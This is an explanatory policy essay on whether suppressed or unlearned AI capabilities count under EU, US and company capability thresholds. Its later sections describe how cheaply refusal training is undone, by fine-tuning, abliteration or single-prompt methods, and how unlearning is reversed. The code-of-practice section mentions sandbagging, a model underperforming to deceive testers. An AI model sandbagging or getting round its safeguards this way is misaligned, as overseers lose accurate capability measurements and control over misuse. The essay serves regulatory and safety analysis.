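# Should suppressed or unlearned capabilities count as present for AI regulatory thresholds?

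## What capability thresholds measure and how a capability can be hidden or removed

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a named task at which a law or company policy imposes duties on an AI model's developer. The task is usually dangerous, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. To keep users from accessing such an ability, developers of large language models can train the model to decline requests, block its answers, try to erase the knowledge, or leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Some of these measures leave a suppressed capability, which the model does not show in normal use but which someone can restore without teaching it from scratch. Anyone who writes or applies a threshold has to decide whether suppressed capabilities count.

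### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Thresholds are a standard way of deciding which companies must meet which obligations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that they are always a compromise, because most risks rise by degrees while a threshold has a fixed cutoff, which must be based on something people can measure. For AI, lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy for its ability. These compute thresholds are expressed in floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26.

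Thresholds based on computation have practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so a regulator can ask for an audit in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this case and adds that only a few companies can afford training runs large enough to meet the threshold, so smaller firms avoid the regulatory burden. It treats this narrow reach as one of the main advantages.

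The amount of computation used to train a model does not reliably track its abilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing regimes and finds none with a duty tied to inference, the computation that a finished model uses when it runs, although the way people use a model can bring out abilities too. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with less computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10^26 operations, so a rule with its only threshold at 10^26 would miss them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took Kaplan's figure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on checking computation.

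The EU combines a capability threshold with a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

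Suppressing a capability doesn't change whether a model meets a compute threshold, because later training can't reduce the computation already used. But it can matter for a model above the threshold, which is presumed to pose systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest that presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk. If the provider has unlearned or blocked the worrying capabilities, whoever assesses this argument must decide whether the model still has them.

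Whether a suppressed or unlearned capability counts as present can affect a developer's duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for EU providers of systemic-risk models: testing the model, including adversarially; assessing and reducing the risks; monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents; and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. Company policies also impose duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models. Nine of these policies used capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve policies called for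 safeguards on deployment, and eleven called for protecting the model against theft. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

### The model, the system, and six reasons for a low score

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the file of numerical parameters that training produces. Customers use a system, which is the weights plus whatever the operator runs around them. That may include filters, account checks, monitoring for suspicious use, and tools such as a web browser. A filter that stopped every dangerous answer would change the system's output but not the weights, so someone who copied the file would have the model without the filter.

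Two common safeguards act on the system around the model. One is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can also switch off a feature, for instance by disconnecting the tool the model uses to run code, but the model keeps its skill in using that tool.

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in place. For internal testing, developers may keep a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training or classifiers. Testing this version gives a better idea of what the model can do without those safeguards.

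Unlearning is more ambitious: it is training meant to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the target by comparison with an ideal. Imagine that the developer had trained the model again from the start without the unwanted material, and write $p^*$ for the probabilities that this ideal model would give to each possible answer. Unlearning then looks for a model whose own probabilities, $p_u$, lie as close to $p^*$ as possible:

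$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $D$ is some measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities. It compares only outputs, and in practice developers check closeness on a limited set of questions, so a model can look close to the ideal and still have the knowledge in its weights.

Ren and colleagues sort the methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge, most often by running training in reverse so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Suppression-intended methods restrict what the model outputs, for example by redirecting its internal signals for a dangerous topic towards random values, and may leave the knowledge encoded in the model. The survey cites recent findings that many removal-intended methods may in practice behave like suppression. Ren and colleagues also suggest that data-protection law may require actual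 removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppressing harmful knowledge does seem enough when the developer keeps the weights private, but this is much more doubtful when anyone can download the model.

Data filtering comes earlier than all of these. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data before first training the model, so there should be nothing to erase, although the model may still piece some of it together from related subjects. Other models have never learned the task, because they are too small or because nothing in their training taught it. Any of these six cases could produce a low score on a test of dangerous ability.

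### Three readings of "has the capability"

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, formally defines a capability as present when a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. This is a sensible start because it rules out lucky correct answers, but regulators still have to choose which prompts to include in the average and whether testers may alter the model first.

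Depending on those choices, "model $M$ has capability $X$" can mean three things. Let $s(M, p)$ be the model's average score on the task when the tester prompts it in manner $p$, and let $T$ be the threshold.

- On the normal-use reading, the model has the capability if $s(M, p_0) \geq T$, where $p_0$ is the plain request of an ordinary user.
- On the best-prompting reading, it has the capability if $\max_p s(M, p) \geq T$. The tester may use worked examples, tools, repeated attempts and jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.
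- On the stated-budget reading, it has the capability if some altered version $M'$ reaches $T$ under the best prompting, and the cost of getting from $M$ to $M'$ is no more than a budget $B$. The alteration will often be fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples.

Each reading covers every model that the one above it covers, because a plain request is one of the possible prompts and leaving the model unchanged requires no resources. A regulator who moves down the list can therefore add models to the regulated class but not remove any. Each reading can apply either to the weights alone or to the whole system with its filters running, and a rule that doesn't specify which will lead to disputes.

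Suppose a hypothetical model called Heron has had refusal training and is tested on cyberattack skill, scored from 0 to 100. When asked plainly, it declines nearly everything and scores 8. It scores 45 with the best jailbreak the testers can find, and 72 after $300 of fine-tuning. All three scores derive from the same starting weights. If the threshold is 60, the rule doesn't cover Heron on the normal-use or best-prompting reading, but does on the stated-budget reading if the budget is at least $300. If the threshold is 40, the rule also covers Heron on the best-prompting reading.

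The best-prompting reading, which looks like the natural middle course, depends in practice on how much the testers spend. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's list include some commitment to full elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. But no tester can try every prompt, because language models read text in fragments called tokens, and there are far more possible strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, conclude that the worst behaviour found by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Testers also have limited budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at how many tokens AI agents needed to solve 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, and found that longer tasks need more. AISI's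 *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that a fixed allowance therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, so the test can understate what the model can do.

The stated-budget reading has the opposite risk. If $B$ is high enough, every model counts as having every capability, because the money would pay for teaching it from scratch. The budget has to be below that level, and to find the level a tester needs a control model, meaning a comparable model that never had the capability. If a control model also reaches 72 after $300 of fine-tuning, Heron's score is not evidence that it had a hidden capability.

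Researchers disagree about when a capability is hidden and when it is absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Che and colleagues treat fine-tuning as another way to elicit a suppressed ability, and they reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of it. They would call an ability recovered this way hidden, while *The Master Key Hypothesis* would arguably call it absent. For a rule about danger, the computation, data and skill needed to bring a capability back to a stated level seem a better guide than the recovery method, because an attacker has little reason to care whether the easiest route is a prompt or a short training run. These requirements are harder to measure, however, because they depend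 on who is trying and what they already have.

### Who can undo what

Whether someone can recover a suppressed capability depends mainly on their access to the model, which comes in four kinds. Users of a hosted model send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and have no access to the weights. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, where customers supply examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Someone who steals the weights of a model that the developer meant to keep private can also run and change them.

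| Measure | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, or training on examples of compliance if the developer's screening lets them through | The same, with no screening |
| Safety classifier | Requests worded to slip past it | Requests worded to slip past it | Run the model without it |
| Switched-off feature | Little, if the operator enforces the block | Little, if the operator enforces the block | Write or install the missing software |
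| Unlearning | Prompts, usually with limited success | Retraining on related material, subject to screening | Retraining on any material |
| Data filtering | Put the missing material into the prompt | Teach the material, subject to screening | Teach the material |

The table lists what an outsider can attempt, but only experiments can show how well each attempt works. Still, it shows why one reading will not suit every model. The best-prompting reading, applied to the whole system, fairly describes what users of a hosted model can reach. For downloadable weights, it leaves out what users can reach by changing the weights. Che and colleagues therefore argue for tampering tests, in which the evaluator changes the weights or internal states as well as the prompts, wherever outsiders could do the same. They note that Meta's reported safety testing before it released the weights of Llama 2 and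 Llama 3 included no such tests.

Existing thresholds mostly do not address this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the European and American compute thresholds, and objects that they all specify what developers must do as capability rises but specify little about who downstream may obtain it. The duty to guard weights against theft is a partial exception. It would make little sense if only the finished product's behaviour mattered, since a thief takes the weights without the classifiers and can train the refusals away. Anyone able to steal weights from a well-defended company can probably also pay for more than $300 of fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning budget suited to a hobbyist with a downloaded model may be too low for this case.

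Access can also change after the assessment. A developer may add a fine-tuning service, publish weights it had kept private, or lose control of them, and in the last two cases it cannot recall the copies. A finding that a hosted model lacks a capability therefore holds only while the model stays hosted.

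## What laws, bills and company policies count as a capability

Whether a rule covers a suppressed capability depends on three details of its wording: whether it applies to the model's weights or the finished system, whether testers switch the safeguards off, and whether it counts what the model could do after modification. Most laws in force avoid these questions by using training computation to decide which developers have duties. The European Union's code of practice addresses them most fully, and under it testers switch safeguards off for capability tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken broadly the same approach, while xAI has set a limit on how its models behave with safeguards on. Very few laws, bills or policies quantify how much modification testers should allow for.

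### How the EU AI Act classifies models

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. This test compares a model's general ability with that of the most advanced models, so removing one dangerous skill will seldom change the result. A model that rivalled the best available in everything except virology would presumably still qualify.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the test for high-impact capabilities. They don't tie these capabilities to a fixed level, because the Commission expects the level to change as models improve, so a developer has no permanent score to stay under. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's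 *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, with fines possible from 2 August 2026.

In practice, classification starts from training computation. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the presumption at 10^25 operations. Under Recital 111, on the Commission's AI Act website, the count covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Unlearning is meant to reduce a capability, so the computation it uses arguably doesn't count. This will rarely matter, because unlearning uses so little computation compared with the original training run.

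Suppression matters more when a provider contests the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission, the provider carries the burden of proof, should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. If the provider instead concedes the capabilities but argues that its safeguards remove the risk, the Commission says that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for leaving the regulated class. The provider can still count those mitigations towards its duty to reduce the risk.

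That settles the question for refusal training and safety classifiers, but unlearning and data filtering could be argued either way. The guidelines strongly advise providers to submit anything that bears on the model's capabilities, including how they curated the data and trained the model. Yet the EU's code of practice lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety mitigation. A provider that left dangerous biology out of training could present this as evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the Commission could reply that filtering is a mitigation and therefore irrelevant. Checking whether the capability is really missing would be the natural way to resolve the conflict, but the guidelines don't define "missing" for a model that can quickly relearn.

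Even if its argument succeeds, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose a provider persuaded the Commission that unlearning had brought its model below the bar for classification, and an outside researcher then restored the lost abilities with a short fine-tuning run. The provider would probably have to notify again, and the Commission could reverse its decision. Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties.

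The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must take into account. The list begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation, and also includes the model's tools and its adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks. These last two criteria come closest to counting what a model could do after a change. An official could cite them to designate a model that had unlearned a skill but quickly relearned it. The *General FAQ* describes the designation power but names no model designated under it. It dates from around the time the duties began to apply, so it is poor evidence about later practice.

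How would anyone measure high-impact capabilities directly? The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to work on this. One report in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes starting with the scores of many models on a varied set of benchmarks. A statistical method called principal components analysis then finds the few underlying dimensions along which the scores vary together. Each model gets a position on such a dimension, which is roughly a weighted sum of its benchmark scores:

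$$c(M) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(M)$$

Here $s_i(M)$ is model $M$'s score on benchmark $i$, after standardisation, and $w_i$ is the weight that the analysis assigns to that benchmark.

One missing subject would have little effect on an average score. In a simplified example, a model scores 80 on each of ten equally weighted benchmarks, and the cutoff is an average of 70. If unlearning cuts one score to 25, the average drops only to 74.5 and the model stays above the cutoff. But a model that underperformed on all ten tests could fall below it, so the method still depends on testers getting the model's best performance.

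### How the EU's code of practice tests them

Once a model is in the regulated class, its provider has to find out how dangerous it is. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, covers this. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways. The chapter's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

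The chapter applies to models rather than finished AI systems, but signatories must also consider the software that might surround a model and the computation available when it runs. Its glossary defines "model" to include many versions, and for risk assessment the term generally covers the most advanced versions and the corresponding versions that "have limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A company that keeps a helpful-only model for internal testing therefore can't assess only the version it sells.

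An appendix requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Its examples of suitable techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computation and added tools. At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario they are assessing. So if the likely misusers could fine-tune the model, its score after fine-tuning is the relevant one.

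This is the stated-budget reading of "has the capability", but without a stated budget. The provider decides which misusers are relevant, and a provider that plans for a lone amateur will test less thoroughly than one that plans for an organised group. The chapter does give a concrete budget when it defines the non-state attackers who might steal the weights. It assumes they have the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months of work and up to €1 million. A provider that protects its weights against such a group would struggle to explain why it tested the model with only $300 of fine-tuning, since the group would presumably use what it stole.

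The rules on testing conditions also treat refusals as measurement errors. Test teams need enough engineering support to fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Where appropriate, they also get the model version with the fewest safeguards and access to the model's internal signals. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, the provider must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

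A signatory defines risk tiers in terms of what the model can do. Safeguards don't count when it measures those capabilities, but they do count later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. If that decision relies on particular safeguards, the signatory has to test how well they hold up, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone disables the safeguards.

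A suppressed capability could most easily go uncounted under the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if a model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. For this comparison, "model" means a single version, so a provider could try to compare a version whose biology knowledge has been unlearned against an older, weaker model and claim the exemption for biological risk. But the benchmarks must follow the chapter's rules for model evaluations, and the provider must not know of any difference in capabilities or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk materially. A provider that has read the research on relearning would struggle to meet that second condition in good faith, though the claim would still depend heavily on the provider's own judgement.

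### Who answers for a modified model

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the initial training that builds its general abilities. Any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A provider that unlearns a capability in its model therefore still has the duties that applied before, unless it successfully contests the model's classification.

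Different rules apply when someone else changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person or company becomes the provider of the modified model only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission's FAQ states the rule more flatly, as applying "specifically when" the modifier exceeds one third. The guidelines' wording is the better one to rely on, because it allows for a smaller modification with a large effect.

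The Commission chose this figure because it expects a change that large to alter the model significantly, in ways the original provider can't reasonably foresee. It made the threshold relative because modifying a bigger model with the same amount of data takes more computation. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

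Restoring a suppressed capability needs nothing like that much computation. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 500,000 times as much. The short runs with which Che and colleagues reversed unlearning were at the small end of this range. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would almost never become its provider under the one-third criterion.

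This leaves the original provider as the only party with duties under these rules. That may be acceptable, because the code of practice already requires the provider to test for fine-tuning attacks based on how it plans to release the model. The provider can do this before release, whereas a regulator would have trouble finding thousands of anonymous modifiers. But this means the duty to anticipate modifications that use little compute has to fall on the provider, since the one-third rule covers almost none of them.

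An alternative is to look at how much a modification changes the model's behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this. An evaluator can test both versions and compare their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or can estimate the change from the type of modification and the amount of data and computation it used. Estimating is generally faster and cheaper. They leave policymakers to decide how large a change makes a model new.

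Pacchiardi and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to become highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, or to forget it, could affect whether the model counts as posing systemic risk, but they leave the question aside. They also know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. This is a problem for any rule that uses computation to identify significant modifications. Comparing behaviour has a weakness too, because an unlearned model might look very different from the original when tested and become nearly identical to it after a few minutes of training.

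American legislators have proposed fixed cutoffs for modified models. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of them with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That fine-tuning cutoff is close to the EU's one-third threshold if the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, but the EU threshold is about eleven times higher if the original was trained with 10^27. Neither would cover the small run in the example above.

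California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with safeguards more directly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, adding tools and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". This definition would have covered tampering that takes few resources. But it also implied that removing a safeguard changes what the model is capable of, whereas on the best-prompting and stated-budget readings, removal may only reveal a capability the model already had.

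### American laws and bills

The state laws that passed select models by training computation. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In Counsel Stack's copy, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model to unlearn something might therefore add slightly to the total, unlike under the EU recital. To count as a frontier developer, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation, so an outsider who restores a capability with little computation doesn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses training computation.

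SB 53 brings capabilities in at a later stage, through the safety frameworks that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish. Each framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers define those thresholds and decide whether to test with safeguards on, but they must then comply with what they published. A company's own definition of a capability can therefore become legally binding in California, so the wording of company policies matters more than their voluntary origins suggest.

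In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a federal bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Its central definition, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or beyond the human level across a broad range of tasks. Under this wording, a developer couldn't escape the ban by training a superintelligent system to act less capable if someone could easily reverse the training.

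The word "easily" is vague. It could refer to the money, skill or time a modification takes, and the summary doesn't specify whose resources count. A large company can easily afford a $50,000 training run, but most hobbyists can't. Even a short run is easy only for someone who has the weights, so the same system might fall under the ban after a leak but not before. This vagueness is a more serious problem here than it would be in a reporting rule, because the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. People need to know in advance what would expose them to those penalties.

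Sanders and Casar would also create a federal agency to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. The agency could do this only if developers can remove such capabilities and it can tell when they have. Treating a capability as removed only when nobody can easily bring it back would be a natural way to connect the two provisions, but the summary applies the test of easy modification only to superintelligence.

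Other federal proposals focus on who does the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organisations for the tests. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. They may therefore see a model before the company adds the filters it plans for customers.

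The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator cap the rate at which a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs to their development. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the first bill to tackle the pace of development directly. If the regulator measured capabilities with safeguards on, a company could stay within a cap on capability growth by training each new model to refuse more, while the underlying abilities grew as fast as before. A cap on inputs such as computation would avoid that problem but would miss improvements in training methods.

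The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The bill's published summary doesn't specify whether testers should first remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it, which could determine whether the model is banned.

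### A treaty based on computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits based on training compute, so suppressing a capability would not affect how they apply. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above about 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Inspectors would locate AI chips and check how their owners use them. No party would have to establish what a model can do, which is useful when the parties don't trust each other.

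These limits wouldn't stop someone from restoring a capability in a model that is already available. The fine-tuning run of 6 × 10^18 operations would use less than a thousandth of the computation at which monitoring starts. But Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent the creation of far more capable systems, and for this purpose it may be reasonable to ignore what people do with current ones. They would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could get around a limit on computation.

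### Company policies before and after safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of the model. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, with the best available settings and supporting software. They should also adjust the tests to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The framework therefore comes close to defining "has the capability" differently for each kind of release.

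To show that a model was below a threshold under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic had to test it without safety training that could hide the capability, and to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. It also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and added software. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody applies mitigations.

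xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, chose a different kind of limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a condition for deployment: the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This measures the behaviour of the system with its safeguards on. A very capable model and a weak one can both meet the condition, provided they refuse equally often.

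The two kinds of test can lead to different requirements for the same model. Suppose the helpful-only version of Heron, a hypothetical model, scores 70 for cyberattack skill, and the finished product answers 3% of restricted requests. Under a policy that measures skill before safeguards and sets the threshold at 60, Heron exceeds the threshold, so the company must have strong safeguards and protect the weights against theft. Under a policy that allows up to 5% of restricted requests to succeed, Heron passes and the result triggers no further requirements.

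Now suppose the company trains a successor whose helpful-only version scores 90, while the product still answers 3%. The threshold before safeguards may now require tighter security, because a thief would get a more dangerous model. The product's result against the limit after safeguards stays the same. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that raises the answer rate to 40%, the product immediately fails that limit, but the capability score stays at 90 because the jailbreak doesn't make the model more capable.

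A threshold measured after safeguards are applied is a good check on what customers can get from a hosted product today. It is a bad way to decide how well to guard the weights or whether to publish them, because people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards. A threshold measured before safeguards are applied suits those decisions, but it doesn't show whether the finished product is safe to sell. The EU's code of practice and the OpenAI framework both use a capability test to decide how much protection a model needs, and then check separately whether the protection is good enough.

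### The texts compared

This table covers the texts that settle at least one of the three details. Safeguards are irrelevant under some of these texts because those texts select models by computation alone.

| Text | What triggers duties or limits | Model or system | Safeguards during the test | Later modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, classification | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Model, though designation can take its tools into account | Mitigations are not grounds for exclusion | The provider's own changes belong to the same model; outsiders generally become providers above one third of the original computation |
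| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that the provider defines by capability | Model, including versions with few safeguards | Off to measure capability, on to check the safeguards | Includes fine-tuning that relevant misusers could do |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, then the large developer's own thresholds | Model | Left to the developer | The developer's later training adds to the total |
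| Massachusetts bill | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Model | Irrelevant | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations creates a newly covered model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary | Broadly human-level or higher capabilities, or the ability to disempower humanity | System | Not specified | Counts if someone can "easily" make the change |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^22 operations (approval) or 10^24 (ban) | Training run | Irrelevant | Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval |
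| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability levels | Model with its best settings and supporting software | Off | Fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability thresholds | Model with supporting software | Off | Fine-tuning within a realistic attacker's means |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | Model | Off, by definition | Not specified in the definition |
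| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to 1 in 20 restricted requests or more | System | On | Not part of the limit |

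## Refusal training, filters and switched-off features

Under several of the rules compared above, testers switch off a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do. This is necessary because the most common safeguards leave the model's abilities in place. A language model learns its facts and skills during its initial training on huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data, mostly examples of declining dangerous requests and rewards for doing so. It makes certain answers less likely, but the model can still produce them.

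### Why the knowledge survives refusal training

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ before refusal training. The developer assigns each answer a reward $r(x, y)$, which is high for declining a dangerous request and low for helping with it. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because a model that drifts too far stops being useful. In the textbook version of this method, the best trade-off is

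$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalises drift, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In a made-up example, a model asked about a dangerous virus gives correct help 30% of the time before refusal training, gives mistaken help 60% of the time, and declines the other 10%. The training reward then multiplies the weight of any help by $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, and leaves the weight of declining unchanged. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the model declines 99.2% of the time, gives mistaken help 0.54% of the time, and gives correct help 0.27% of the time. Correct help is now very rare, but it is still half as likely as mistaken help, as before. Someone who cancels the penalty gets the original 30% back without teaching the model any virology.

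Actual training only approximates this formula and can change a model in other ways, but the formula helps explain why so few examples can undo refusal training. The examples only have to cancel a general tendency to decline, which takes much less data than teaching the subject.

*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, reviews research on models' internals that supports this view. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depended on a small set of patterns in the numbers a model passes from one layer to the next as it processes text. When they deleted the patterns, the model stopped refusing. Hobbyists developed this into a technique called abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Later work found that newer models spread refusal over more patterns, some of them specific to a topic, so crude versions of the technique can fail. Researchers also found that models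 represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, so a model that has lost its refusals may still classify a request as harmful internally and answer it anyway.

### What it costs to undo refusal training

The best-known prices for undoing safety training date from 2023 and 2024 and are very low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that one team undid that of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model for under $200 of computation, and that another needed only about one hundred examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an attack that used ten examples and cost less than $0.20. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though OpenAI has kept the model's weights private, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it.

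Newer results are similar. *Fool's Gold* describes GRP-Obliteration, a method that strips refusals using a single unlabelled prompt. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that in a May 2026 test, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes. The models then answered questions about poisons and wrote code for stealing credit card details. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked, which depends on what the models had learned.

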